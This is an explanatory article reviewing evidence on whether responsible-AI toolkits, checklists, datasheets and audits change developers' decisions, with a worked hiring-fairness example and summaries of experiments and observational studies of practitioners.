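# Why responsible-AI toolkits and audits often fail to change what developers do

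## What toolkits, checklists and audits ask of developers

Responsible AI (RAI) is the work organisations do to make AI systems fair, safe, explainable, private and accountable. Much of that work relies on published aids, such as software that measures bias, lists of questions for a team to answer, templates for describing a dataset, and procedures for reviewing a finished system. Companies, universities and governments have released hundreds of these aids since the late 2010s. They are mainly for practitioners, meaning anyone who helps build or ship an AI system, including engineers, data scientists, designers and product managers.

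Toolkits, checklists and audits rest on the expectation that a practitioner who measures or writes down a possible harm before release will act on it and so change the product. Researchers have tested that expectation less often than the number of tools might suggest. *The Third Moment of AI Ethics* (Hladikova, Wang and Martinho, 2025) cites several earlier studies in which practitioners valued ethics guidance but did not apply it.

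### Four kinds of instrument

A toolkit is software, or a set of written materials, that helps practitioners find or reduce harms. The best-known toolkits are code libraries for fairness, such as IBM's AI Fairness 360, Microsoft's Fairlearn and Google's Fairness Indicators. *RAI Guidelines* (Constantinides, Bogucka and colleagues, 2024) describes all three as ways to address bias in algorithms. A data scientist gives the library a table holding each person's group, the model's decision and, for most measures, the correct answer. The library returns the rates for each group. AI Fairness 360 also contains algorithms for shrinking a gap between groups by changing the training data or the way the model learns. Teams use AI Fairness 360 while they prepare data and train a model.

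A checklist is a list of questions or tasks for a team to complete at set stages of a project. Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist is one example. In *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025) divided AI projects into nine stages, from deciding whether a system is worth building to monitoring it after release. Among the tools with any evidence of testing, they found only two that covered all nine stages, and the Microsoft checklist was one of them. The European Union's expert group on AI wrote a comparable self-assessment list, ALTAI, which *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) describes as a practical guide organised around seven requirements.

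Documentation is a structured record of the origin, uses and limits of a dataset or model. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the datasheet, which a team fills in when it collects or compiles data. It covers the data's source, main characteristics, possible biases and applicable regulations. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, which gives a trained model's intended use, performance figures and known limitations, so a team can complete it only once the model exists.

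An audit is a structured review of an AI system. People whom the company employs or hires carry out an internal audit, while an outside party carries out an external one, sometimes because a law requires it, as New York City's does for some hiring software. The US Government Accountability Office, which inspects federal programmes for Congress, has published an Accountability Framework for AI with key questions and procedures for auditors. The framework is the other tool that Kuehnert and colleagues found to cover every stage, although an auditor can inspect results only after a team has produced some.

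Toolkits, checklists, documentation and audits require different things of a development team. Running a toolkit requires data and an afternoon of coding, and a checklist requires a meeting and candid answers. Documentation takes time to write, often by people who are reluctant to do it. An audit requires access to records that someone must have kept. These produce a number, a set of answers, a document or a list of findings, and someone still has to decide what to do with the result.

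### From principles to tools

Toolkits, checklists and audits followed a wave of ethics statements. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools, Mark Frameworks* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 80 AI ethics frameworks since 2016. By 2019 more than 20 firms had written their own, according to *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (Schiff, Rakova and colleagues, 2020). Google's principles included "Avoid creating or reinforcing AI bias". An engineer who agrees with that principle still does not know which groups to compare, which measure to use, or how large a gap is too large. Some firms went further. IBM, for example, gave its employees recommended actions and questions, but Schiff and colleagues found other documents that were no more specific than a mission statement.

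Researchers and companies responded by trying to turn the principles into procedures. A 2019 review by Jessica Morley and colleagues found 106 tools and methods, which they sorted by ethical principle and by stage of development. They judged the vast majority severely limited in usability. A year later, Schiff and colleagues argued that there were in one sense too many tools, because developers with limited time had no good way to tell which one worked in which setting. Many tools also came without enough instructions for developers to apply or troubleshoot them.

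The supply of toolkits kept growing. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, adopted AI principles in 2019. Its *Tools for trustworthy AI* set out a framework for comparing ways to put them into practice, to serve as the basis for a public database. In a 2024 paper, Constantinides and colleagues counted 613 toolkits in the database. Papademas and colleagues counted 938 tools on 17 July 2025, about 50% more. The database was still growing in November 2026, and many of the new entries were for language models and AI agents.

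That total includes more than fairness toolkits. In the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, the word "tools" covers "almost anything that helps make AI more trustworthy", including workshops and standards. An automated process adds popular code repositories. In June 2026 the OECD added an entry for a product that detects unusual water use in Amazon's buildings. The OECD also removes initiatives that nobody has updated for two years, so the total can fall.

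Kuehnert and colleagues searched the research literature and found 1,313 papers after removing duplicates. They kept 226 tools that gave concrete methods and made clear who should use them or at which stage. Only 82 of these (36.3%) came with evidence that anyone had checked whether the tool was usable or effective, even though the reviewers accepted a hypothetical case study or a test of the code as evidence. Of the 82, 78% addressed the work of developers and 18.3% addressed the work of organisational leaders. Most are therefore directed at people who write code, who may not have the final say on what their employer releases.

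### A hiring example

A hypothetical hiring case shows the uses and limits of a fairness toolkit. An employer tests the model it uses to shortlist job applicants on 100 people from group A and 100 from group B. The test data label 60 people in A and 30 in B as qualified. The model shortlists 60 people from A, 54 of them labeled qualified, and 30 from B, 27 of them labeled qualified. From these counts, a toolkit can compute several fairness metrics, which compare how a model treats different groups.

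| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate: shortlisted, out of all applicants | 60/100 = 60% | 30/100 = 30% |
| True positive rate: shortlisted, out of those labelled qualified | 54/60 = 90% | 27/30 = 90% |
| False positive rate: shortlisted, out of those labelled unqualified | 6/40 = 15% | 3/70 = 4% |
| Precision: labelled qualified, out of those shortlisted | 54/60 = 90% | 27/30 = 90% |
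| Accuracy: decisions that match the label, out of all applicants | 88/100 = 88% | 94/100 = 94% |

Equal opportunity requires that qualified people have the same chance of selection whichever group they belong to. In the table, this means equal true positive rates, and the model meets this standard exactly. Equalised odds is stricter because it also requires equal false positive rates. The model fails it, since an applicant labelled unqualified has a 15% chance of being shortlisted in group A and a 4% chance in group B. The model also fails demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates, because group B's rate is half of group A's.

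US employment practice has a rule of thumb for that last comparison, the "four-fifths rule", which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, has used since 1978. Agencies will generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 2024). The invented model's ratio of 0.5 is below that threshold. Raghavan and Kim, writing in the *Georgetown Law Technology Review*, describe how computer scientists and practitioners came to use this ratio to measure whether a tool complies with the law. In their example, an employer selects 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants, and the resulting ratio of 74% falls short.

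Under the rule, a gap smaller than one-fifth can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not count if it comes from small numbers. The small-numbers exception would not apply here, because with 100 applicants in each group, chance alone would produce a 30-point gap less than once in ten thousand tries. Computing the ratio is only the first step. An employer can defend a procedure that shows adverse impact by validating it, for example with data showing that it predicts important elements of job performance. The EEOC expects a validity study to include a search for alternatives with less adverse impact.

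In July 2026 the National Law Review reported that the EEOC planned to rescind the guidelines, with a final rule projected for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, and that other agencies could go on applying them. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposed rescission went to the White House for review. No final rule appears to have followed by early December. If the guidelines are rescinded, the Civil Rights Act would still have its own provisions on disparate impact, which cover practices that disadvantage a group, whether or not intent is shown. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, former EEOC chair Burrows (2026) gives the Act's test for any screening device as "does it actually measure what the job requires?"

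Suppose the team decides to raise the ratio to 0.8. If it leaves group A's shortlist alone, it has to shortlist 48 people from group B. Only 30 people in B carry the "qualified" label, so at least 18 of the 48 will be people whom the data label unqualified. A better model would not remove the difficulty, because within each group the following always holds:

selection rate = share labelled qualified × true positive rate ÷ precision

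When two groups have the same true positive rate and the same precision, the ratio of their selection rates must equal the ratio of their shares labelled qualified. Here those shares are 30% in B and 60% in A, so the ratio is 0.5. To reach 0.8, the team must give up one of the two equalities. It could keep the true positive rate at 90% in both groups by shortlisting 27 qualified and 21 unqualified people from B, but precision in B would drop from 90% to 56%. Or it could leave B's shortlist unchanged and cut A's from 60 to 37, which would remove at least 17 people labelled qualified.

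A toolkit can calculate all of these figures, but it cannot determine which one to use. Someone who favours equal opportunity will point out that equally qualified people already have equal chances and that the model did not create the difference between the two pools. Someone who favours the selection ratio will answer that the "qualified" label may reflect past discrimination, and that a selection rate does not depend on the label. Schiff and colleagues imagine a conscientious engineer who picks a plausible metric, applies it and explains the choice openly. They argue that even this engineer leaves most of the wider questions about discrimination and inequality unanswered.

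Whether the label can be trusted matters a great deal in practice. If it came from managers' past ratings, and the managers overlooked 15 good candidates in group B, then the true number of qualified people in B is 45. The model has shortlisted between 27 and 30 of them, so its real true positive rate in B is between 60% and 67%, but the toolkit still shows 90%. The trade-off in reaching the four-fifths ratio changes too. Of the 18 extra people who looked unqualified, as many as 15 could be good candidates, leaving perhaps 3 who are not. The team couldn't discover this from the original table and would have to find out how the managers made their ratings.

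Each option also disadvantages different people. If the team shortlists more people from group B, the employer pays for more interviews, and some applicants prepare for interviews that don't lead to a job. If it shortlists fewer from group A, qualified people in that group lose a chance at the job. If it changes nothing, group B continues to reach the interview stage at half the rate of group A. The data scientist running the software may have no authority to make these decisions about the business and people's prospects.

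How much of this a developer notices depends on the tool. One beginners' program in the OECD catalogue, built on Fairlearn, has the user upload a spreadsheet and choose a group column and an outcome column, then reports each group's approval rate and the difference between the rates. On the hiring data it would show approval rates of 60% and 30% and a gap of 0.30. It would not show the equal true positive rates, and a beginner might not know to look for them.

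Other instruments can draw attention to the open questions. A good datasheet would record who assigned the "qualified" label. A checklist could prompt the team to discuss who loses under each option, and an auditor could ask for evidence that the label corresponds to job performance. These instruments work only if someone answers the questions seriously and has the authority to act on the answers.

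### Four things a study can measure

Researchers can judge whether a toolkit, checklist or audit works by looking at awareness, use, decisions or the resulting system. Awareness means that developers have heard of it and know what it is for. Use means that they run the software or complete the form. Decisions include choices to collect new data, move a threshold or delay a launch. For the resulting system, researchers can examine whether the released product treats people differently.

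Developers can know about an instrument and use it without changing their decisions or the system. The hiring team may know Fairlearn well, run it every week, get a ratio of 0.5 each time and paste the chart into a slide, yet keep the same model, which produces the same shortlists. A survey of that team would record full awareness and use. The team may also decide to investigate the label, then ship the old model because the deadline has arrived. Even a change to the system may not help anyone much. For example, the team could reach a ratio of 0.8 by adding 18 people from group B at random.

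A change in practice means a decision or a released system that differs because someone used a tool or carried out an audit. This causal link is hard to establish because it requires some comparison with what the team would otherwise have done, and companies rarely keep a record of that. Symbolic compliance is the usual name for adopting the forms, roles or reviews that satisfy a requirement while building what the organisation would have built anyway.

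Kuehnert and colleagues draw a related distinction between usability, or how easily practitioners can adopt a tool, and effectiveness, or whether using it brings the claimed benefit in the real world. Below, effectiveness means, slightly more concretely, whether using a tool changes decisions or systems. Much of the published testing concerns usability. Constantinides and colleagues put their 22 guidelines into an interactive tool and interviewed 14 researchers, engineers, designers and managers at a large technology company. The participants found the guidelines usable across roles and said the guidelines encouraged reflection early in a project. These interviews are good evidence of usability, but they don't show whether any of the 14 later built something differently.

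Hladikova and colleagues tested their own tool on the autonomous driving industry by emailing a survey to 40 companies. They received nine responses, seven of them complete. Respondents found the tool relatable, but nine responses are too few to support broad conclusions about the industry, and approving of a tool doesn't mean a company will change its vehicle designs. The low response rate may suggest that such tools get little attention, though busy companies ignore surveys for many reasons.

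Four obstacles recur in explanations of why developers do not change what they build. Members of the same team can hold conflicting values, so one may see the ratio of 0.5 as a defect to fix and another as an accurate reflection of the applicants. Companies under commercial pressure put revenue and release dates ahead of work that delays them, and engineers who raise ethical concerns often lack the organisational power to press them. Guidance may not fit the setting. Driving specialists told Hladikova and colleagues that even a tool with a section written for their industry needed more precise instructions and examples. Developers may also lack experience. Constantinides and colleagues cite research finding that those newer to machine learning tend to use only a few of a toolkit's metrics and methods, while experienced developers often go beyond what it offers.

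## Experiments on whether codes, reminders and guidance change decisions

Company records rarely show what developers would have decided without a tool, but researchers can approximate this with an experiment. They randomly assign people to groups, give the tool to only some groups, and compare the groups' decisions. If the groups are large enough, they will be alike on average in other respects, so a difference in their decisions probably comes from the tool.

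Researchers have seldom run experiments on whether codes, reminders and guidance change the decisions of people who build AI. Only two of the 161 studies that Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* used controlled experiments. The experiments below tested a code of ethics, a reminder about bias, a technical guide, arguments about fairness and a datasheet. None took place inside a company that was preparing a product for release.

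### A code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computing, describes its code of ethics as a basis for ethical decision-making. In 2018 it updated the code for the first time since 1992. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether reading the code affects what developers say they would do. The code covers computing in general, but many AI guidelines also work by giving developers principles to consult.

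The researchers first tried interviewing people about their own ethical decisions, but concluded that participants might not remember them or might not want to discuss them face to face. They used short scenarios (vignettes) instead, writing some from questions tagged "ethics" on a forum for software engineers and borrowing others from an earlier study of business students. They tested 21 vignettes on nine graduate students and kept 11, favouring those on which the students disagreed because people don't need a code to make easy choices.

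The participants were 63 students on a third-year software engineering course and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined having just joined a fictional company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the others that the ACM code was the backbone, showed them a short version and linked to the full text. For each vignette, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

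McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference on any of the 11 vignettes, for students or for professionals. They also tracked whether students had opened the code or spent at least thirty seconds on the company description. Excluding the two students who had done neither did not change the result.

The answers to a vignette about collecting user data show what can and cannot be concluded from this finding. The percentages below come from McNamara and colleagues' published counts, and some rows do not add up to 100 because of rounding.

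| Group | First action | Unsure | Second action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students shown the code (29) | 28% | 21% | 52% |
| Students not shown the code (34) | 44% | 21% | 35% |
| Professionals shown the code (49) | 31% | 10% | 59% |
| Professionals not shown the code (56) | 39% | 14% | 46% |

People who saw the code chose the second action more often, by 16 percentage points among students and 13 among professionals, but chance can easily produce such gaps in groups this small. For the professionals, the 95% confidence interval runs from a decrease of about 6 points to an increase of about 32. The data are therefore compatible with the code having no effect, and also with it changing the answers of almost a third of developers.

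If the code raised the share of professionals choosing an action from 45% to 55%, an experiment with 49 people in one group and 56 in the other would detect the change only about one time in six. Detecting it four times in five would require about 390 people in each group. A ten-point change could still be worthwhile, because a code costs little to distribute and thousands of developers might read it. McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that a larger sample might have produced significant results.

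Testing many vignettes at once also makes small effects harder to identify. Among professionals, the largest gap was on a vignette about intellectual property, where 71% of those shown the code and 50% of the others chose the first action. In a single comparison, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in forty. But the researchers made 11 comparisons in each of two groups, so at least one such gap was quite likely even if the code had no effect. The difference was no longer significant after they applied a standard correction for multiple comparisons. Among students, the gap on the same vignette was two points in the opposite direction.

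There is little sign that the code helped even modestly on the two vignettes that resembled real scandals. In one, respondents decided whether to download company data to a personal drive to work at home, which recalls a dispute between the self-driving car company Waymo and Uber. Among professionals, 84% chose to stay at work instead, whether or not they had seen the code. The other involved writing software to evade a test, as Volkswagen had done to pass emissions inspections. Of the professionals shown the code, 43% said they would write the software, compared with 38% of those not shown it.

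Almost all the professionals (100 of 105) said ethical behaviour was definitely or probably important for success in an organisation. Yet 42 of the 105 (40%) were willing to write the test-evading software. Agreeing that ethics mattered in general evidently did not determine what they would do in a particular case.

The control group had just read that their employer had strong ethical standards, which also made it harder for the code to show an effect. The experiment measured what the code adds to such a statement, and a comparison with no statement might have come out differently. McNamara and colleagues cite several earlier studies in other fields in which people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, and others that found no significant effect.

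McNamara and colleagues did find one difference, between students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal when asked a follow-up question about the news and those who didn't. None of the 19 who mentioned it said they would write the test-evading software, compared with 12 of the other 44 (27%). The difference was statistically significant (p = .013), meaning a gap at least this large would appear about 13 times in a thousand if mentioning the scandal were unrelated to the answer. The researchers suggest that developers might decide differently if they saw how their own choices resembled well-known scandals.

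This idea is promising, but the experiment did not test it, because the researchers did not choose at random which students knew about Volkswagen. Students who follow the news may differ from their classmates in other ways, and anyone who recognises a scandal also knows which answer looks bad. Only one professional mentioned the story, so the researchers could not check the result among experienced developers. A proper test would show the story to a random half of participants. More recently, *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) is about using "sticky stories" to engage practitioners who are not already champions of responsible AI.

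### Reminders, technical guidance and better data

*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) gave about 400 machine learning engineers a task and measured what they built, whereas a vignette records what people say they would do. Most of the engineers were students in a machine learning bootcamp at a large research university, who did the task as graded homework. These students had 1.2 years of work experience on average, and 31% had already worked as software engineers at a household-name company. The researchers also hired 60 freelancers, who had nearly four years' experience on average.

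Every engineer had to write a program that predicts a person's score on a mathematics test from biographical details of the kind found on a job application. The data came from an OECD survey of adult skills. Each engineer trained a model on one sample and then applied it to 20,000 new people, whose real scores the researchers knew. This produced 8.2 million predictions. The researchers also had the models score candidates who were identical except for gender, to see whether gender alone changed the prediction.

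The researchers randomly assigned engineers to four groups. The control group received biased training data, drawn from a sample that did not represent the population. The trial's registration, *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill and Dell'Acqua, 2019), describes it as a "dataset of convenience" with a realistic selection bias against women. A second group received representative data. A third received the biased data and a non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased. A fourth received the same data and reminder, plus a short, jargon-free paper on how to correct for an unrepresentative sample. Such corrections typically give more weight to the kinds of people the sample has too few of.

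Within each group, the researchers also randomly varied the incentives. Students had to reach either a lower or a higher accuracy to pass, and those who passed could earn either less or more extra credit for the same improvement.

The reminder made the engineers' models more accurate, but it did so mainly by reducing variance and not by reducing bias. Bias here means that errors lean in one direction, for example when a model consistently gives women scores that are too low. Variance is the scatter of the errors around their average. The two add up to the usual measure of inaccuracy:

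mean squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors

In an invented example, a model underestimates women's scores by 20 points on average, and its errors have a standard deviation of 30 around that average. Its mean squared error is 20² + 30² = 1,300. If the engineer works more carefully and halves the standard deviation to 15, the mean squared error falls by about half, to 20² + 15² = 625, but the model still underestimates women's scores by 20 points on average.

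Such an improvement in accuracy can even make decisions less equal. Suppose an employer interviews everyone with a predicted score of at least 280, and the model underestimates women by 20 points on average but does not underestimate men. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30, a man whose true score is 290 has a 63% chance of an interview, while a woman with the same true score has a 37% chance. Reducing the standard deviation to 15, with the bias unchanged, raises his chance to 75% and lowers hers to 25%. Cowgill and colleagues do not report that this happened in their experiment, but because it can happen, a gain in accuracy is weak evidence of a gain in fairness.

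Engineers who understood the guidance in the technical paper reduced bias. Most engineers did not follow it, and their models were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua had anticipated in the registration that programmers might misunderstand the new techniques, ignore them or apply them incorrectly.

These findings need some care because the researchers could randomize who received the paper but not who understood it. The engineers who understood it may already have been more skilled, and might have built less biased models anyway. Those who did not follow the advice will tend to compare badly with the whole reminder group, because the ablest people in the guidance group have been set aside. Some may also have lost time on a method they never got to work. The experiment does show that giving engineers correct, readable advice does not ensure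 that they use it.

Better data had a larger effect. Cowgill and colleagues found that biased predictions came mostly from biased training data, and that engineers who received representative data produced less biased models. About one-third of the benefit came through effort, as engineers with the better data spent more hours on their models and responded more strongly to the incentives. The researchers argue that an extra hour of work achieves more when the data are good, so engineers have more reason to put it in.

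This suggests that a toolkit or guide can give only limited help to an engineer with poor data, who lacks better information and also has less reason to work hard on the problem. In a company, collecting a new dataset may require a budget and a manager's approval, and the engineer who runs the fairness software might not be able to get either.

The researchers also found no evidence that engineers who were women, members of minorities, or low scorers on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased code. Mixed-gender teams could still have an advantage. Two men's models were more likely to make similar errors, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's cancelled out more of them. The published summary gives no effect sizes for any of these results, so readers cannot use it to compare the effect of a reminder with that of, for example, a larger reward.

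### Fairness arguments and managers

Engineers do not usually decide whether a company will use a system. *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz, 2020) describes a separate experiment with business decision-makers. The researchers showed them randomly assigned arguments of the kind that activists make about AI and fairness, then asked them about using AI.

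Participants who read arguments that algorithmic bias is inescapable were more likely to abandon the AI in favour of manual review, and they expected more lawsuits and bad publicity. The effect persisted even when the AI reduced gender and racial disparities, and when the company could feasibly invest in engineering to make the system fairer. Arguments that compared the AI with the existing way of making decisions had the opposite effect.

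Arguments about ethics can change decisions without helping the people affected. Suppose an employer's human reviewers shortlist women at half the rate of men, and a model would shortlist them at 70% of the men's rate. A manager who learns that the model is biased and rejects it is right about the bias, but leaves women worse off than if the employer had used the model. Guidance that reports a system's faults without reporting those of the alternative could lead managers to this mistake.

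The researchers also tested what they call "scientific veneer", or giving an argument a scientific appearance. It changed what managers did, but did not help arguments for AI more than arguments against it. A company might therefore respond to how an ethics document looks as well as to what is in it.

Not all participants had experience with such decisions. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz report in their *Online Appendix for "The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism"* that 49% of people in one sample and 40% in the other said they worked, or might work, in a role with decisions like those in the survey. Participants also made their choices in a survey, where abandoning the AI had no consequences for them.

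### Datasheets and noticing a problem

A developer has to notice a problem before deciding what to do about it. Boyd's doctoral dissertation, *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (2020), tested whether datasheets help people notice problems. Boyd recruited 23 people who worked with machine learning, including 12 employees and 8 students, and gave each of them about 25 minutes to plan a project while thinking aloud. Boyd randomly assigned 11 of them to receive a datasheet with the data and the other 12 to receive no datasheet.

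The project was for an imaginary chain of jewellery shops that wanted to use face recognition to identify repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. Boyd deliberately built ethical problems into it. About 71% of the 171 photographs appeared to show men and 89% appeared to show white people, which could make the system less accurate for women and people who were not white. The datasheet documented this imbalance and the possibility that the people in the photographs might not have consented to their use.

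Ten of the 11 people with a datasheet opened it without encouragement. Seven of the 11 raised an ethical issue before anyone asked, compared with four of the 12 who had no datasheet. A difference at least that large in either direction would occur by chance about one time in five, so the counts are only suggestive. In Boyd's recordings, four of the seven first raised an issue while reading the datasheet, and the other three while looking at the photographs or the project description.

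One participant skimmed the datasheet and joked that its section on confidentiality was somebody else's concern. The participant then reached a question about the dataset's impact on the people in it and read that nobody had analysed this. "Now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable," the participant said, and began to consider whether using the photographs was acceptable. The designers of datasheets hope the documents will work this way, but one person's reaction cannot show how often they do.

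The participants without a datasheet could also see the problems. In the interview after the task, all eight who had not yet raised an issue did so, three in response to general questions and five when Boyd asked directly about ethics or law. Boyd suggests that simply asking developers about possible ethical issues could help a lot. A regular form might stop working if people got into the habit of answering "no", so Boyd proposes asking at irregular intervals.

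There is much less evidence about decisions, because participants made few of them during the short session. The four who considered replacing the dataset entirely all had the datasheet, but a participant without one considered stopping the project. Those who wanted to correct the racial imbalance disagreed about the goal. Some wanted the photographs to match the shops' customers, some wanted equal numbers from each group, and one wanted them to match the criminal population. Noticing the imbalance did not guarantee a sensible remedy, since another participant who noticed it planned to digitally darken the skin of people already in the photographs.

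The issues in Boyd's experiment were probably easier to see than they would be in much ordinary work. Racial bias in face recognition was already well known, and the sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests that followed the killing of George Floyd. A datasheet might be more useful for a problem that is not in the news, or people might miss the problem anyway. A small experiment on one dataset cannot show which is true.

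### Why there is so little evidence

Researchers who test responsible-AI tools usually don't test whether the tools change decisions. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) examined 37 publications that discuss evaluations of 27 tools. Most evaluations concerned usability, and only four publications directly discussed claims about effectiveness. One of the four was a case study of a workshop guide in a classroom, and another covered a series of pilot workshops. The reviewers finished their search in December 2022 and chose the tools for variety, so their counts don't represent the whole field.

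Usability is easier to test than effectiveness. A researcher can watch a data scientist use a program for an hour and see whether they understand the charts. Testing effectiveness requires following a project for months and comparing it with projects that did not use the tool. Berman and colleagues note that the people who develop these tools have limited resources and often evaluate the tools themselves, and that companies seldom let researchers observe their work. The tools can also change during a study, whereas an experiment normally assumes that everyone in a group receives the same version. For goals such as fairness, people disagree about what to measure.

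A good usability result can even be misleading. Designers often aim for tools that fit into a team's existing workflow with little or no extra code, and evaluators then check whether they do. But the tools are built because existing ways of working do not prevent harm, and Berman and colleagues argue that some tools may be effective only if the team changes how it works. A checklist that delays a launch while engineers investigate a label might be rated inconvenient even though it is working as intended.

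Evaluators also tend to study one person at a time. In one evaluation that Berman and colleagues reviewed, participants played the decision-maker for a team and read an analysis supposedly written by a teammate. This made the study manageable but left out the conversation in which a real team would argue about the analysis. Many evaluations used well-known public datasets on criminal reoffending, credit or income, which are convenient, but participants may have already seen them in lessons about bias.

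Education researchers face some of the same difficulties, including pupils who change classes during a study. Berman and colleagues point out that the field has still developed standards for testing whether a new curriculum works, and that the US Department of Education runs a "What Works Clearinghouse" to assess the evidence. Berman and colleagues found no equivalent collection of evaluations for RAI tools.

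### From an experiment to a company under deadline

The participants in these experiments had few reasons to ignore an ethical problem. A developer who refused to write the test-evading software in McNamara and colleagues' questionnaire did not have to tell a manager or miss a release date. The researchers acknowledge that they measured intentions and that real situations usually offer more than two options. Deadlines at a company might make developers less willing to object than their answers suggest. The answers could also be too pessimistic, because lawyers or colleagues at the company might stop the project.

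The bootcamp task came closer to real work, since the engineers wrote programs and had a grade at stake. But the grade depended on accurate predictions for a representative population, so an engineer could expect a better mark for correcting the bias against women. At a company, a manager may reward the engineer for finishing on time, or for accuracy on data with the same bias as the training set. In the second case, correcting the bias could make the engineer's results look worse. The experiment cannot show whether a reminder would still work under those incentives, but most engineers disregarded the technical guidance even with a grade at stake, which is not encouraging.

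The engineers also worked alone and finished when they submitted their predictions. In a company, someone who finds a problem has to persuade other people to spend time on it, possibly several times before release. One of Boyd's participants said, "It's important to be able to raise your voice without losing your job." Boyd's experiment ended when each participant had made a plan, so nobody else had the chance to reject it.

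Companies could learn more by experimenting on their own procedures. A company could introduce a checklist to a random half of its product teams and record which launches each half delayed, altered or cancelled. If random assignment was impractical, it could introduce the checklist in some divisions first and compare the change in their decisions with the change elsewhere over the same period. Berman and colleagues list this second approach, called difference-in-differences, among the methods that other fields use when they cannot run a randomised trial. Either design would need many teams, because most launches would probably go ahead unchanged in both groups.

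## Watching developers use the tools, and the part played by experience

An experiment can show that a guide or a datasheet changed people's answers without showing how they used it. To find out how, some researchers have watched practitioners work with a toolkit or questioned them as they worked, often asking them to think aloud. These studies can show where someone misunderstands a metric or skips a warning. But they are small, and people who know they are being watched may take more care than they would at work, or may hurry to finish before the session ends.

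### Deleting the sensitive attribute

Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, watched 11 industry practitioners use Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. The participants had an average of three years' machine learning experience, and all had come across fairness problems at work, but none had used a fairness toolkit. Before the session, each participant used the records of about 650 Portuguese secondary school students to build a model predicting who would need extra tutoring. During the session, they explored both toolkits for half an hour, chose one, and tried to use it to find and reduce unfairness in their own model.

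Nine of the 11 assumed that sex was a sensitive attribute, meaning a characteristic that could lead the model to treat people unfairly. Seven of them tried to address this by removing or ignoring such attributes. "To make the model fair, I'd rather just remove it before training," one said. None of the seven considered whether other features might carry the same information.

An invented example shows why this often fails. An employer has records on 100 men and 100 women. Its managers rated 60% of the men and 30% of the women as good workers. Ten of the men and 60 of the women have worked part-time, but within each sex, part-time work made no difference to the ratings. A developer deletes the gender column and trains a model to predict the rating from part-time work alone.

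| | Men rated good | Women rated good | Everyone rated good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has worked part-time | 6 of 10 | 18 of 60 | 24 of 70 = 34% |
| Has only worked full-time | 54 of 90 | 12 of 40 | 66 of 130 = 51% |

The model learns to give people who have worked part-time a lower score, because most of them are women and the managers gave women lower ratings. If the employer shortlists everyone with the higher score, it shortlists 90% of the men and 40% of the women. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.44, far below four-fifths, even though the model had no access to anyone's gender.

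Deleting the gender column was still better than doing nothing here. A model that included gender could have scored every man at 60% and every woman at 30%, and the employer might have shortlisted no women. But Deng and colleagues warn that leaving out sensitive attributes can also increase disparities. For example, a career break might predict later performance for men but not for women, and a model without the gender column could not learn the difference. If the team discards the column altogether, it also can't measure the gap, since the toolkit's calculation requires each person's group.

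Knowing the subject can make people more careful. *Surfacing Differences in Practices When Building Fair Machine Learning Systems* (Noritsyna, 2022), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, describes practitioners planning a model for a medical task. Some knew that certain diseases are more common in one sex or race, which may have discouraged them from simply removing those attributes.

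### Changing the problem to suit the software

Seven participants in the tutoring study first planned to predict a number, such as a student's grade. Five of them switched to classification, in which a model sorts people into categories, when they found that the toolkits gave more help with it. Only two participants objected to letting the software determine the type of model.

The switch could make a real product worse. If the pass mark is 10 out of 20, a model that predicts only "pass" or "fail" groups a student heading for a 9 with one heading for a 2, and a school with few tutors would want to tell them apart. The toolkit did change what these participants built, but they made the change to suit the toolkit, and it did not in itself help the students.

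Most participants also copied code from tutorials, and only one tried to reason through the implications of a choice of metric or sensitive attribute. Programmers often copy examples, usually without harm, but when they copy code for a fairness toolkit they may also copy the tutorial's choice of metric, which may have suited a different decision about different people.

Some of the difficulty lies with the toolkits. Michelle Lee and Jatinder Singh compared six open-source toolkits with what practitioners needed. In a talk about the work, *Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits*, Lee (2021) asked whether toolkits were fit for commercial use. Thirunahari's student slides on the study, *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits*, list compatibility problems, poor integration with other tools, inadequate documentation and a need for more complex algorithms. Noritsyna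 adds that the toolkits' average usability scores in Lee and Singh's study were below 70, the minimum benchmark for a passable system, and that the toolkits gave little help outside building and evaluating a model.

Ten of the 11 participants in the tutoring study said a toolkit had to fit easily into their existing workflow before their workplace would adopt it. Deng and colleagues also ran an online survey, in which one respondent said AI Fairness 360 was hard to apply to many of their company's models because those models did not sort people into two categories. Developers now have more tools to choose from. *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (2025) identified 50 fairness projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, some better maintained than others. A team that builds a neglected tool into its product may have to fix it later or remove it.

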